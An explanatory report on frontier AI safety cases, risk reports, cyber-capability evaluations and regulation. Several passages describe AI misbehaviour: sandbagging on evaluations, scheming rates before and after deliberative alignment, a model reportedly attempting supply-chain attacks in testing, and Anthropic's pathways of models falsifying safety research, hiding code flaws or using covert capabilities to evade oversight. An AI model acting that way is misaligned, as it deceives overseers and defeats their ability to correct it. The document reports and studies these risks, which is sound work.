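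For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. Uplift has a narrower meaning here than usual, because the AI must raise the attacker to a higher tier, such as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

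This definition leaves out the number of attacks. In the earlier toy example, if AI let criminals attack 300 times a year instead of 200 without making them more skilled, the damage would rise from $20 million to $30 million, but the template would record no uplift. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest research on it.

Developers can save work by testing only the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. This inference is more reliable for people than for AI. The best agent on BountyBench failed most of the easiest tasks but solved three much harder ones.

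The tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden string of text by breaking into a system. One set covers finding flaws and another exploiting them. The pass mark should come from experiments on people. Suppose data analysts solve 10% of the challenges with only an internet search, and apprentices solve 35%. If analysts who use the AI reach 20%, the inability claim holds, and if they reach 35%, it fails. These scores would be sound measurements of puzzle-solving, but nobody knows whether 35% means one successful attack on a power company in a hundred attempts or one in a million. Goemans and colleagues add that volunteers in a study may lack the motives and practical constraints of real attackers, and that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model does badly on.

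### Whether the tests drew out the full ability

A low score supports an inability argument only if the model could not have done better. Goemans and colleagues assume, without offering evidence, that only two other explanations for a low score are important: the evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

To avoid underestimating a model because evaluators made too little effort, they recommend giving it tools such as a web browser, building software to help it plan, and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of successful attacks. Evaluators should keep improving this setup until further work brings little gain. Fine-tuning is also their main evidence against sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides its abilities, because it should bring those abilities out. In 2024 they thought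 the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception, and they accepted that fine-tuning could fail if the examples were poor. A hostile state might also have better examples than the evaluators, such as a private database of software flaws.

The template proposes a cautious pass mark to address several of these doubts. If apprentices score 35%, the developer might set the model's limit at 20%. But the right margin depends on how much ability the tests missed, and the margin is needed because that amount is unknown.

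More recent testing suggests that it is hard to reach the point where models gain little from a larger budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes simulated attacks in which models could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that they read and write. AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that budget. It also tested two versions of the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, a short time apart. The newer version solved a simulated network called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. A developer whose safety case relied on the earlier result would have needed a new one, even though it had not announced a new model.

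### Could a leading model still make the argument?

By May 2026, Mythos Preview could complete the six longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow cyber tests every time. AISI estimates that each would take a human expert at least eight hours. The hardest test since then is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

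The models were told only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and a typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both are well within the $1,000 and several weeks that the template allows for a data analyst.

The test's limits are good reasons to doubt that the models could reliably break into a well-defended company. No human defenders were watching the network, some standard Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

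They do much less to support an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model could *not* raise a data analyst to the level of an apprentice. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, as the template requires. If a model can compromise a hardened network when given only an objective, a data analyst could supply that objective too. No developer could credibly claim inability for either Astra model, and OpenAI doesn't claim it. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

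GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy does not establish inability either. A model has to fail the easiest relevant tests to show that, and Zero Energy was the hardest AISI had. Weaker models may still be judged incapable, but perhaps not for long. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading models on cyber tests by six to ten months in 2025, and that the gap later narrowed.

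Developers of the strongest models now have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for instance, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in one set of attacks meant to bypass its cyber safeguards. The developer again has to show what that score means outside the test. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues scored 16 arguments that a developer might use. The criteria were how soon the developer could make the argument, how much confidence it could give, and how well it would work for very powerful AI. No argument got full marks on all three.

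### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice it refers to. Clymer and colleagues, and Buhl and colleagues in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), both recommend safety cases partly because other industries already use them. If AI safety cases work differently, the record of those industries is little evidence of how well they will work.

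The critics' main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly defend a finished model at release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it stayed in the air during tests. They want an AI safety case to cover the choice of training data, the training methods and the developer's organisation, and to continue until the model is withdrawn from use.

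This is a fair description of the cyber template, though Goemans and colleagues do include monitoring and revision after release. The two versions of Mythos Preview also show how quickly a safety case that describes a single moment can become outdated. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers know how a wing's thickness affects its strength, while AI developers often cannot predict which abilities a training decision will produce. Until they can, a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence for a model than for a wing, and developers will have to rely more on tests.

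Feakins and colleagues also object that the template supports the claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. The missing argument would be that novel attacks start small, that the developer notices them, and that it shuts the model down before they spread. Goemans and colleagues themselves list reasons to doubt this: harm could spread faster than anyone responds, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. An open-weight model also can't be recalled. Even if the argument held, it would show only that novel attacks would do limited harm, whereas the template claims that there is no risk.

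Feakins and colleagues also complain that the AI literature does not define its hazards consistently. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask how this applies to a model that has learned the wrong goal. It is unclear whether the wrong goal is a hazard from the start or only once the damage could reach billions, and who decides. The cyber template is less vulnerable to this complaint because it defines cyber risk as harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights, and describes each type of attacker in detail. However, it does not specify how much harm is unacceptable.

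### What their alternative adds

Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They examine two hazardous events. In one, the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the other, it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

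On weapons, they note that the developer cannot completely remove relevant information from the training data. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds *deliberative alignment*, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The duty holder then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as increased flattery of users.

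This record would help a reviewer see who decided what, and why, but not how much risk remained after each safeguard. Feakins and colleagues mention an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But these rates come from tests. If a model carried out a million tasks a day and schemed in 0.5% of them, it would scheme 5,000 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model does each time and how much harm follows.

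The alternative therefore leaves all four measurement gaps open. The critics partly concede this, acknowledging that AI lacks the industry standards from which other fields derive their safety requirements, and they call for research to develop some. They also examine only two of many possible hazardous events, so their top goal needs the same unproved claim of completeness as the cyber template. They propose a named duty holder, a hazard log and a record of decisions at each stage. These improvements are worth having partly because none of them requires a unit of harm.

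### When severity has no limit

Extinction poses a problem for any calculation that multiplies likelihood by severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if there is even a negligible chance that a model causes an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. The risk is then infinite as well, whatever the likelihood:

0.01 × ∞ = 0.000001 × ∞ = ∞

A safeguard that made the catastrophe ten thousand times less likely would not change the result. The calculation could not justify releasing any model with a non-zero chance of catastrophe or show which safeguard to add first.

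The critics propose the British ALARP rule, which requires further safeguards until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But if severity is infinite, any safeguard that lowers the chance of harm at all is worth an infinite amount, so the duty holder could never stop adding safeguards.

Assigning a finite severity avoids the paradox, but the result then depends on a guess at a tiny probability, as it did with DALYs. Suppose a regulator values each prevented death at £2 million. A safeguard that lowers the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million is then worth £16 billion, and one that lowers it by one in a billion is worth £16 million. For AI, nobody can tell which of these two reductions a safeguard achieves.

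### Paperwork and biased reasoning

Safety cases can fail even in fields with established measures. Feakins and colleagues cite Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 for the idea of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes. An aircraft has a much clearer purpose than a general-purpose AI model, so a defined use evidently does not prevent paper safety.

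Habli and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They also acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation. Industries have adopted them mostly because they seem sensible. Habli and colleagues reply that safety cases work when people treat them as a way of thinking about safety and not just as a document. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because people can always blame a failed safety case on the wrong attitude. An outside reviewer who can reject the argument is a more practical defence.

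In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers who have to write a case for safety will start looking for reasons to believe in it, especially because the company probably wouldn't stop if they couldn't make the case. Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that collects the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of employees, with outside experts to review it.

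Greenblatt fairly sets out the best objection to this proposal, which concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. This lack of evidence counts in favour of release if critics must prove danger, and against it if developers must prove safety. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that one would provoke strong action. As a compromise, a developer could include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

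A reader of the post replied that renaming the document would do little to change what researchers are willing to write. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case already collects evidence of risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI versions they also reject. At least one anecdote favors safety cases. A contributor to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that working out what a comprehensive safety case would need was the only reason they noticed a neglected problem, that many copies of a model might share the same fault. Nobody seems to have tested which format leads researchers to find more risks, though it would be fairly easy to give two groups the same evidence about a model with known faults and ask one for a safety case and the other for a risk report.

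### Attaching a probability to the argument

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, but its readers also want to know how confident to be. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate this for a small part of the cyber template with seven components. If the claim holds only when all seven are sound, and the doubts about them are independent, the probabilities multiply. To be 95% confident in the claim, a reader has to be about 99.3% confident in each component:

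0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

A complete case would be even harder to make. If it had 30 components, each held with 99% confidence, the overall confidence would be about 74%. It is hard to imagine anyone being 99% sure that a set of puzzles represents attacks on a power company.

The calculation may be too pessimistic. If several components depend on the same assumption, they tend to be true or false together, and the overall confidence is higher than the product of the individual confidences. A developer could also support one claim with several arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 1%. Barrett and colleagues suggest investigating such structures, but independence is hard to achieve when every argument relies on tests of the same model by the same evaluators.

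The safety case also needs a probability for each component. Barrett and colleagues compare the task to judging a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20, a listener can be 95% confident in the next one. Frontier AI safety cases have no such record, because there are few of them and nobody has recorded which ones proved right. The researchers instead had language models play a panel of experts who revise their estimates in rounds. This process is easy to repeat, but its estimates can still be wrong, and simulated experts differed considerably from human ones on some of Murray and colleagues' questions.

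Even well-founded 95% confidence in a safety case would not settle whether to release a model. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that the total existential risk from a company over its lifetime might have to stay below 0.25%. Suppose a sound safety case would rule out catastrophe. With 95% confidence, there is a 5% chance that the case is unsound, so the risk stays below 0.25% only if the chance of catastrophe given an unsound case is below 5% (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). The safety case provides no estimate of that chance. Car and aircraft industry standards specify how much assurance each level of danger requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent, so each developer decides for itself when it has done enough.

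They still found the exercise useful because it showed which doubts mattered most. They recommend that outsiders search for defeaters with the explicit aim of breaking the argument, which would also partly address Greenblatt's concern.

### A broader safety case

The cyber template deals with one kind of misuse. Habli and colleagues propose a much wider structure, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It weighs safety against other values such as fairness, connects technical claims with social ones, and follows established safety practice. Its four parts cover ethics, the whole system in which the AI operates, models built for a specific purpose, and general-purpose models.

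One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that it recommends a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The argument about the model could show that training penalised this mistake, and the argument about the system could show that a doctor would catch it. The ethical argument might address whether the system works equally well for all patients, and whether they and their doctors keep a real say in the treatment.

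The BIG argument can therefore include harms that the cyber template leaves out, such as discrimination, but it provides no common unit for comparing them. Suppose one version of the sepsis system saves ten more lives per thousand patients than another, but works less well for one ethnic group. Habli and colleagues would require the hospital to justify its choice to the people affected or their representatives. This wouldn't determine which version to choose, but it would give the hospital a way to reach a decision that others can challenge. The hospital can also count outcomes, since it knows how many patients it treats and can follow what happens to them.

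Habli and colleagues stress that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. Someone with certain motives and resources has to use it in a particular setting. The developer of a public chatbot that is good at hacking would therefore have to describe every likely attacker and every likely target's defences, and would still need a risk threshold to compare the result with.

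## Safety cases and risk reports written by AI developers

A nuclear plant's operator writes its own safety case, but a regulator can reject it and keep the plant shut. AI developers write comparable documents about frontier models, and for the most part they also decide whether their own argument is good enough. A *safety framework* sets out how a company will judge and limit the risk from its models. In a *risk report* or a safety case, the company then makes the safety argument for particular models. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims.

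### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Feakins and colleagues complained that AI safety cases mostly defend a finished model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses the training stage instead. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In August, OpenAI paused the largest such run it had planned while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

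OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. Bu describes the operational practices in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

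The dissent report addresses Greenblatt's worry about biased reasoning well, but it does less to address commercial pressure, because the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Individual vetoes suit a field where such rigor is hard to achieve, because a leader can stop a run without proving that its risk exceeds an agreed number. However, leaders can also approve a run without agreeing on how much risk they have accepted.

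### Anthropic's argument, claim by claim

Anthropic piloted its risk reports in 2025. It said at the time that it chose the name because it was not arguing that it had reached a specific, pre-determined level of risk. Anthropic published the latest, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. The 186-page report considers catastrophic risks from misaligned models, from AI that automates research, and from chemical and biological weapons.

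The section on misalignment contains the most explicit argument. It deals with a model that has wide access inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government, and misuses that access in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The model might falsify safety research, for example, or hide a flaw in code that a future model could exploit. Anthropic lists eight such pathways and divides the risk roughly as follows:

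total risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + deliberately engineered misalignment + pathways missing from the list

*Pervasive* misalignment affects a model's behaviour in many different situations, while *context-dependent* misalignment appears only in some. For each of the first three terms, the risk depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and the chance that nobody would stop the harm in time. Eight claims then describe the parts of this sum in words.

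| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | Somebody or something prevents catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
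| 6 | The same for pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

Covert capabilities are the abilities a model would need to deliberately undermine oversight without getting caught. The argument depends heavily on Claim 1, because much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic looked for serious misalignment and did not find it. The less likely the search was to detect such misalignment if it existed, the weaker this evidence is.

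Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers start with a 5% suspicion that a model is pervasively misaligned, and that their tests would expose such a model nine times in ten. The tests find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

If the model is good at hiding, so that the tests would expose it only twice in ten, the same clean result leaves

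(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4%

The remaining risk is about eight times higher, on identical test results.

Claim 3 also shows how the report combines weaker judgments of likelihood into a stronger one. Anthropic supports the claim with four arguments. It judges this kind of misalignment "unlikely" based on each of the first two, which are its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, which are experiments in which it trained models to misbehave and the way it trained the models in question. From all four together, it concludes that the misalignment is "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the arguments are largely independent, but at least two of them share an assumption. The argument from earlier models assumes that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, so it fails if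 Claim 1 fails, and the alignment assessment would also be much weaker evidence.

Readers can also derive very different risk estimates from the same words, even when they interpret those words in ordinary ways. For pervasive misalignment, one reader might take "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and nobody prevents the harm. Another might choose 5% and 55%, which leaves about 2.3%, more than seven times as much.

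### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has gradually raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models. In February 2026, it put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 at "Very low but not negligible". In April, after developing Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised the risk by a level in its August report, and a later system card (the document that accompanies a new model) describes the risk of catastrophic harm "as low rather than very low".

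The system card attributes this change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Changing the rating for this reason is sensible, but it means that a single word reflects both how dangerous the models seem and how far Anthropic trusts its own judgement. A reader cannot tell whether "low" means a small risk that Anthropic has measured well or a very small one that it has measured badly.

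Verbal risk ratings are also easy to confuse. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of another system card, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" when a later section listed it as "very low". Seven weeks later, "low" became the official rating in the August report. The June mistake was presumably clerical, but readers could spot it only by comparing the two passages, because they had no calculation to repeat.

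The report lists four ways its assessment might be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and context-dependent misalignment might be both harder to find and more harmful. Each suggests observations that could change the rating, such as serious misbehaviour in ordinary use that earlier tests had missed. But to bind the company, a report would have to specify in advance how many such observations, out of how many tasks, would raise the rating from "low" to the next level. The NRC's goal for core damage is numerical, so a nuclear operator whose estimate rises from one in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 5,000 has missed it, however the operator describes the risk.

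A simpler kind of observation led Anthropic to downgrade its February rating for biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) explains that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on outside contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges in that time. Before the downgrade, Anthropic had one of its models search these exchanges for harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged as high-risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

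This is a rare case with an exposure count, and finding 62 unexplained transcripts in 133 million exchanges is somewhat reassuring. But the search could have missed dangerous conversations, and the count cannot show whether anyone got closer to a weapon. Anthropic had also been wrong about which traffic its filters covered, and choosing more carefully between "low" and "very low" could not have corrected a safety argument that relied on that mistake.

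### What outside reviewers could say

METR has published the most detailed disagreement. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report that rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Much of the dispute concerned a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and adds that METR's own research has shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR considers the results "little evidence" about the overall level of risk.

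METR disputed the inference, but the conclusion could still be true. This kind of review is useful because it requires no agreed unit of harm. A reviewer only has to ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the risk had been higher.

By August, Anthropic's rating for this risk was "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, finds the company noticeably less confident in that rating because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic also reports in its later system card that METR's testing of Anthropic's newest models gave results consistent with part of the company's own assessment.

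The reviews arrive late. The May review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic had already developed Mythos Preview. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, but METR's review of its misalignment section did not appear until 20 October.

Reviewers' access has also varied. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 using its own measurements of the model and evidence that Anthropic had not published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also from METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact this review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced wider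 access for independent evaluators.

Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of its own governance, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the trust had not requested a review of the August report, and urges it to do so next time. The August report does include a review by Claude, the family of models under assessment, but this review is circular in the same way that Jackson and colleagues noticed when AI is used to estimate the risks of AI.

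### Who sets the limit and who can refuse

A few developers' documents contain numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, includes among severe harms a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. Together, these thresholds imply a value of about $20 million per death, though the framework does not present them as an exchange rate. Sixty incidents that each killed one person would not meet this part of the definition.

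The figures set a severity but no probability, so they do not distinguish a model with a one in ten chance each year of contributing to such a disaster from one with a one in 100,000 chance. OpenAI requires the remaining risk to be within "acceptable levels" before release, and decides partly by "holistic judgment" whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

The framework is stricter than this suggests in two ways. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, which places the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the threshold. It also commits to recording why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification, which requires a developer to decide before release what would change its mind.

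Google DeepMind's approach is closer in name to a traditional safety case. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case before the external launch of any model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. The case must show that the company has reduced the risks to manageable levels, and an internal governance body judges whether it does.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a model report to an outside body, the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary and is one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The report describes the model, the assessment of its risks and the reasons for going ahead. Developers still define their own risk tiers and test of acceptability. They also commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going "beyond best practice" (quoted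 in METR, 2025). That definition at least encourages comparison with what other developers do.

| Document | Who sets the risk threshold | How it is expressed | Who can reject the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | OpenAI | Judgement on each safety case | Any one of the senior leaders reviewing it |
| OpenAI's governance framework | OpenAI | "Acceptable levels", with numbers for severity only | OpenAI |
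| Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic | Phrases such as "low" | Anthropic, though outsiders can disagree publicly |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | Manageable risk at set capability levels | An internal governance body |
| EU model report | The developer | The developer's own tiers and criteria | The developer, then the European Commission |

The Commission's role is the closest to that of a nuclear regulator. Under the AI Act it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. But developers do not need its approval before release, so the Commission has to find a fault and then act, whereas a nuclear regulator can withhold permission.

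### What the American state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that AI changes so fast that early rules might entrench bad practice. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims. California must still decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be, which is important because officials can verify very little about a vague promise.

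New York and Illinois followed with similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their frameworks. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The Illinois law, SB 315, adds an annual independent audit from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require one.

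### Auditing a company against its own standard

An auditor with good access can check a great deal even when the company has written the standard. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists model evaluations, logs, monitoring systems and code among the things an auditor might examine. An auditor who compared the filters' logs with the list of platforms where Anthropic's models were running might have found the contractor gap months earlier. OpenAI's guidelines require a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time. If an auditor found records of 400 such alerts, three of them unacknowledged at the deadline, and no pauses, the auditor would not need to know how much harm might have followed to conclude that the company had broken its rule three times.

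The auditor can also follow METR's example and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but cannot decide whether "low" is low enough. The problem is milder in accounting, where a company prepares its own accounts but an outside body defines what counts as profit. An AI developer currently writes its own risk report and also defines what counts as low risk.

This arrangement rewards vagueness. A company that promises a dissent report for every training run can fail an audit by omitting one, but it could hardly fail if it had promised only to keep risk acceptable. The company can also change the standard. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The changes may have been justified, since a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But an auditor who looked only at the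 current text could find full compliance both before and after a change that allowed a model to pass.

The criticism applies especially to Anthropic's policy, which the company calls voluntary. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the third version's fundamental design principle is flexibility, and that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. An auditor can help by checking each change as well as the current rules. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing its recent versions with the changes marked.

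Using in-house auditors exposes fewer of a company's secrets, but they may be less independent than an outside firm, according to the paper on internal audit. Another question is who counts as a competent auditor. OpenAI has backed two California bills on the subject, one to create an infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one to set standards for AI auditors.

A shared standard would help more than better auditors, because frontier AI has little established good practice for an auditor to check against. On 12 October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) called for developers to help create that practice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. The institute wants to work with companies and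 other technical bodies on best practice that could later inform formal standards.

This would give auditors a standard that no single company had written for itself, even if the companies had helped to write it. No one would have to use it, however. AISI states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. A developer that disagreed with the institute's view of good practice could keep its own framework and stop giving the institute access.

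## Hazard levels: from biosafety laboratories to AI models

AI developers each write their own standard partly because nobody has agreed how to sort models by danger. Microbiology laboratories, nuclear sites and factories have hazard scales. Sites at the same level follow the same rules, so a laboratory that handles tuberculosis doesn't have to work out for itself which doors and filters it needs. Anthropic copied the idea in 2023, and a proposal from November 2026 would have the US government set levels for AI.

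### What decides the level in older systems

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe four biosafety levels for laboratories.

| Biosafety level | Typical organism | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open bench, hand-washing |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that could spray droplets |
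| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Two sets of doors, air that flows only inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed laboratory, usually full-body suits with their own air supply |

The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC advised level 2 for routine diagnostic tests and level 3 for growing the virus, which produces far more of it. Specialists set the level without a formula, by considering how easily the organism infects people, how ill it makes them, whether a treatment exists and what the staff plan to do. They can check their judgement against decades of records of infections caught at work.

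The US Department of Energy (DOE) sorts nuclear facilities more mechanically, by the amount and type of radioactive material inside. Category 1 is the most dangerous and consists mainly of large reactors. Under the department's 1992 standard, 900 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in category 2, and 8.4 grams put it in category 3. The department calculated these thresholds from radiation doses. An accident with 8.4 grams could give somebody 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem, or about thirty years of natural background radiation. Other materials have different thresholds in grams because each threshold corresponds to the same dose. For a mixture, analysts divide each amount by its threshold and add the results, so a building with half the threshold amount of plutonium and 60% of the threshold amount of another material scores 1.1 and counts as category 3. The department recalculated the thresholds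 in 2018, after scientists had produced better dose data.

Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) grade safeguards rather than hazards. They come from IEC 61508, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. Each level is a range of permitted failure rates, with one set of ranges for safeguards that act rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, and a second set for those that act frequently or continuously.

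| Level | Chance of failure each time it is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if it works constantly |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

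Suppose a boiler would burst once in ten years without an automatic shutdown, and its owner will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The shutdown may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed (0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002), which requires safety integrity level (SIL) 2. If the owner will tolerate only one burst in 50,000 years, the shutdown must meet SIL 3. Engineers therefore need a risk threshold before they can choose a level. Software fails through design flaws rather than wear, so the standard prescribes stricter design and testing methods at higher levels instead of requiring a measured failure rate.

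An AI safeguard's failure rate can look like a safety integrity level (SIL). For instance, GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards had a refusal rate of 91.5% under attack, and the corresponding failure rate of 8.5% is within the range for SIL 1. But an attacker, unlike a boiler, looks for the conditions under which a safeguard fails and can keep trying. With ten independent attempts at the same rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%.

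### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

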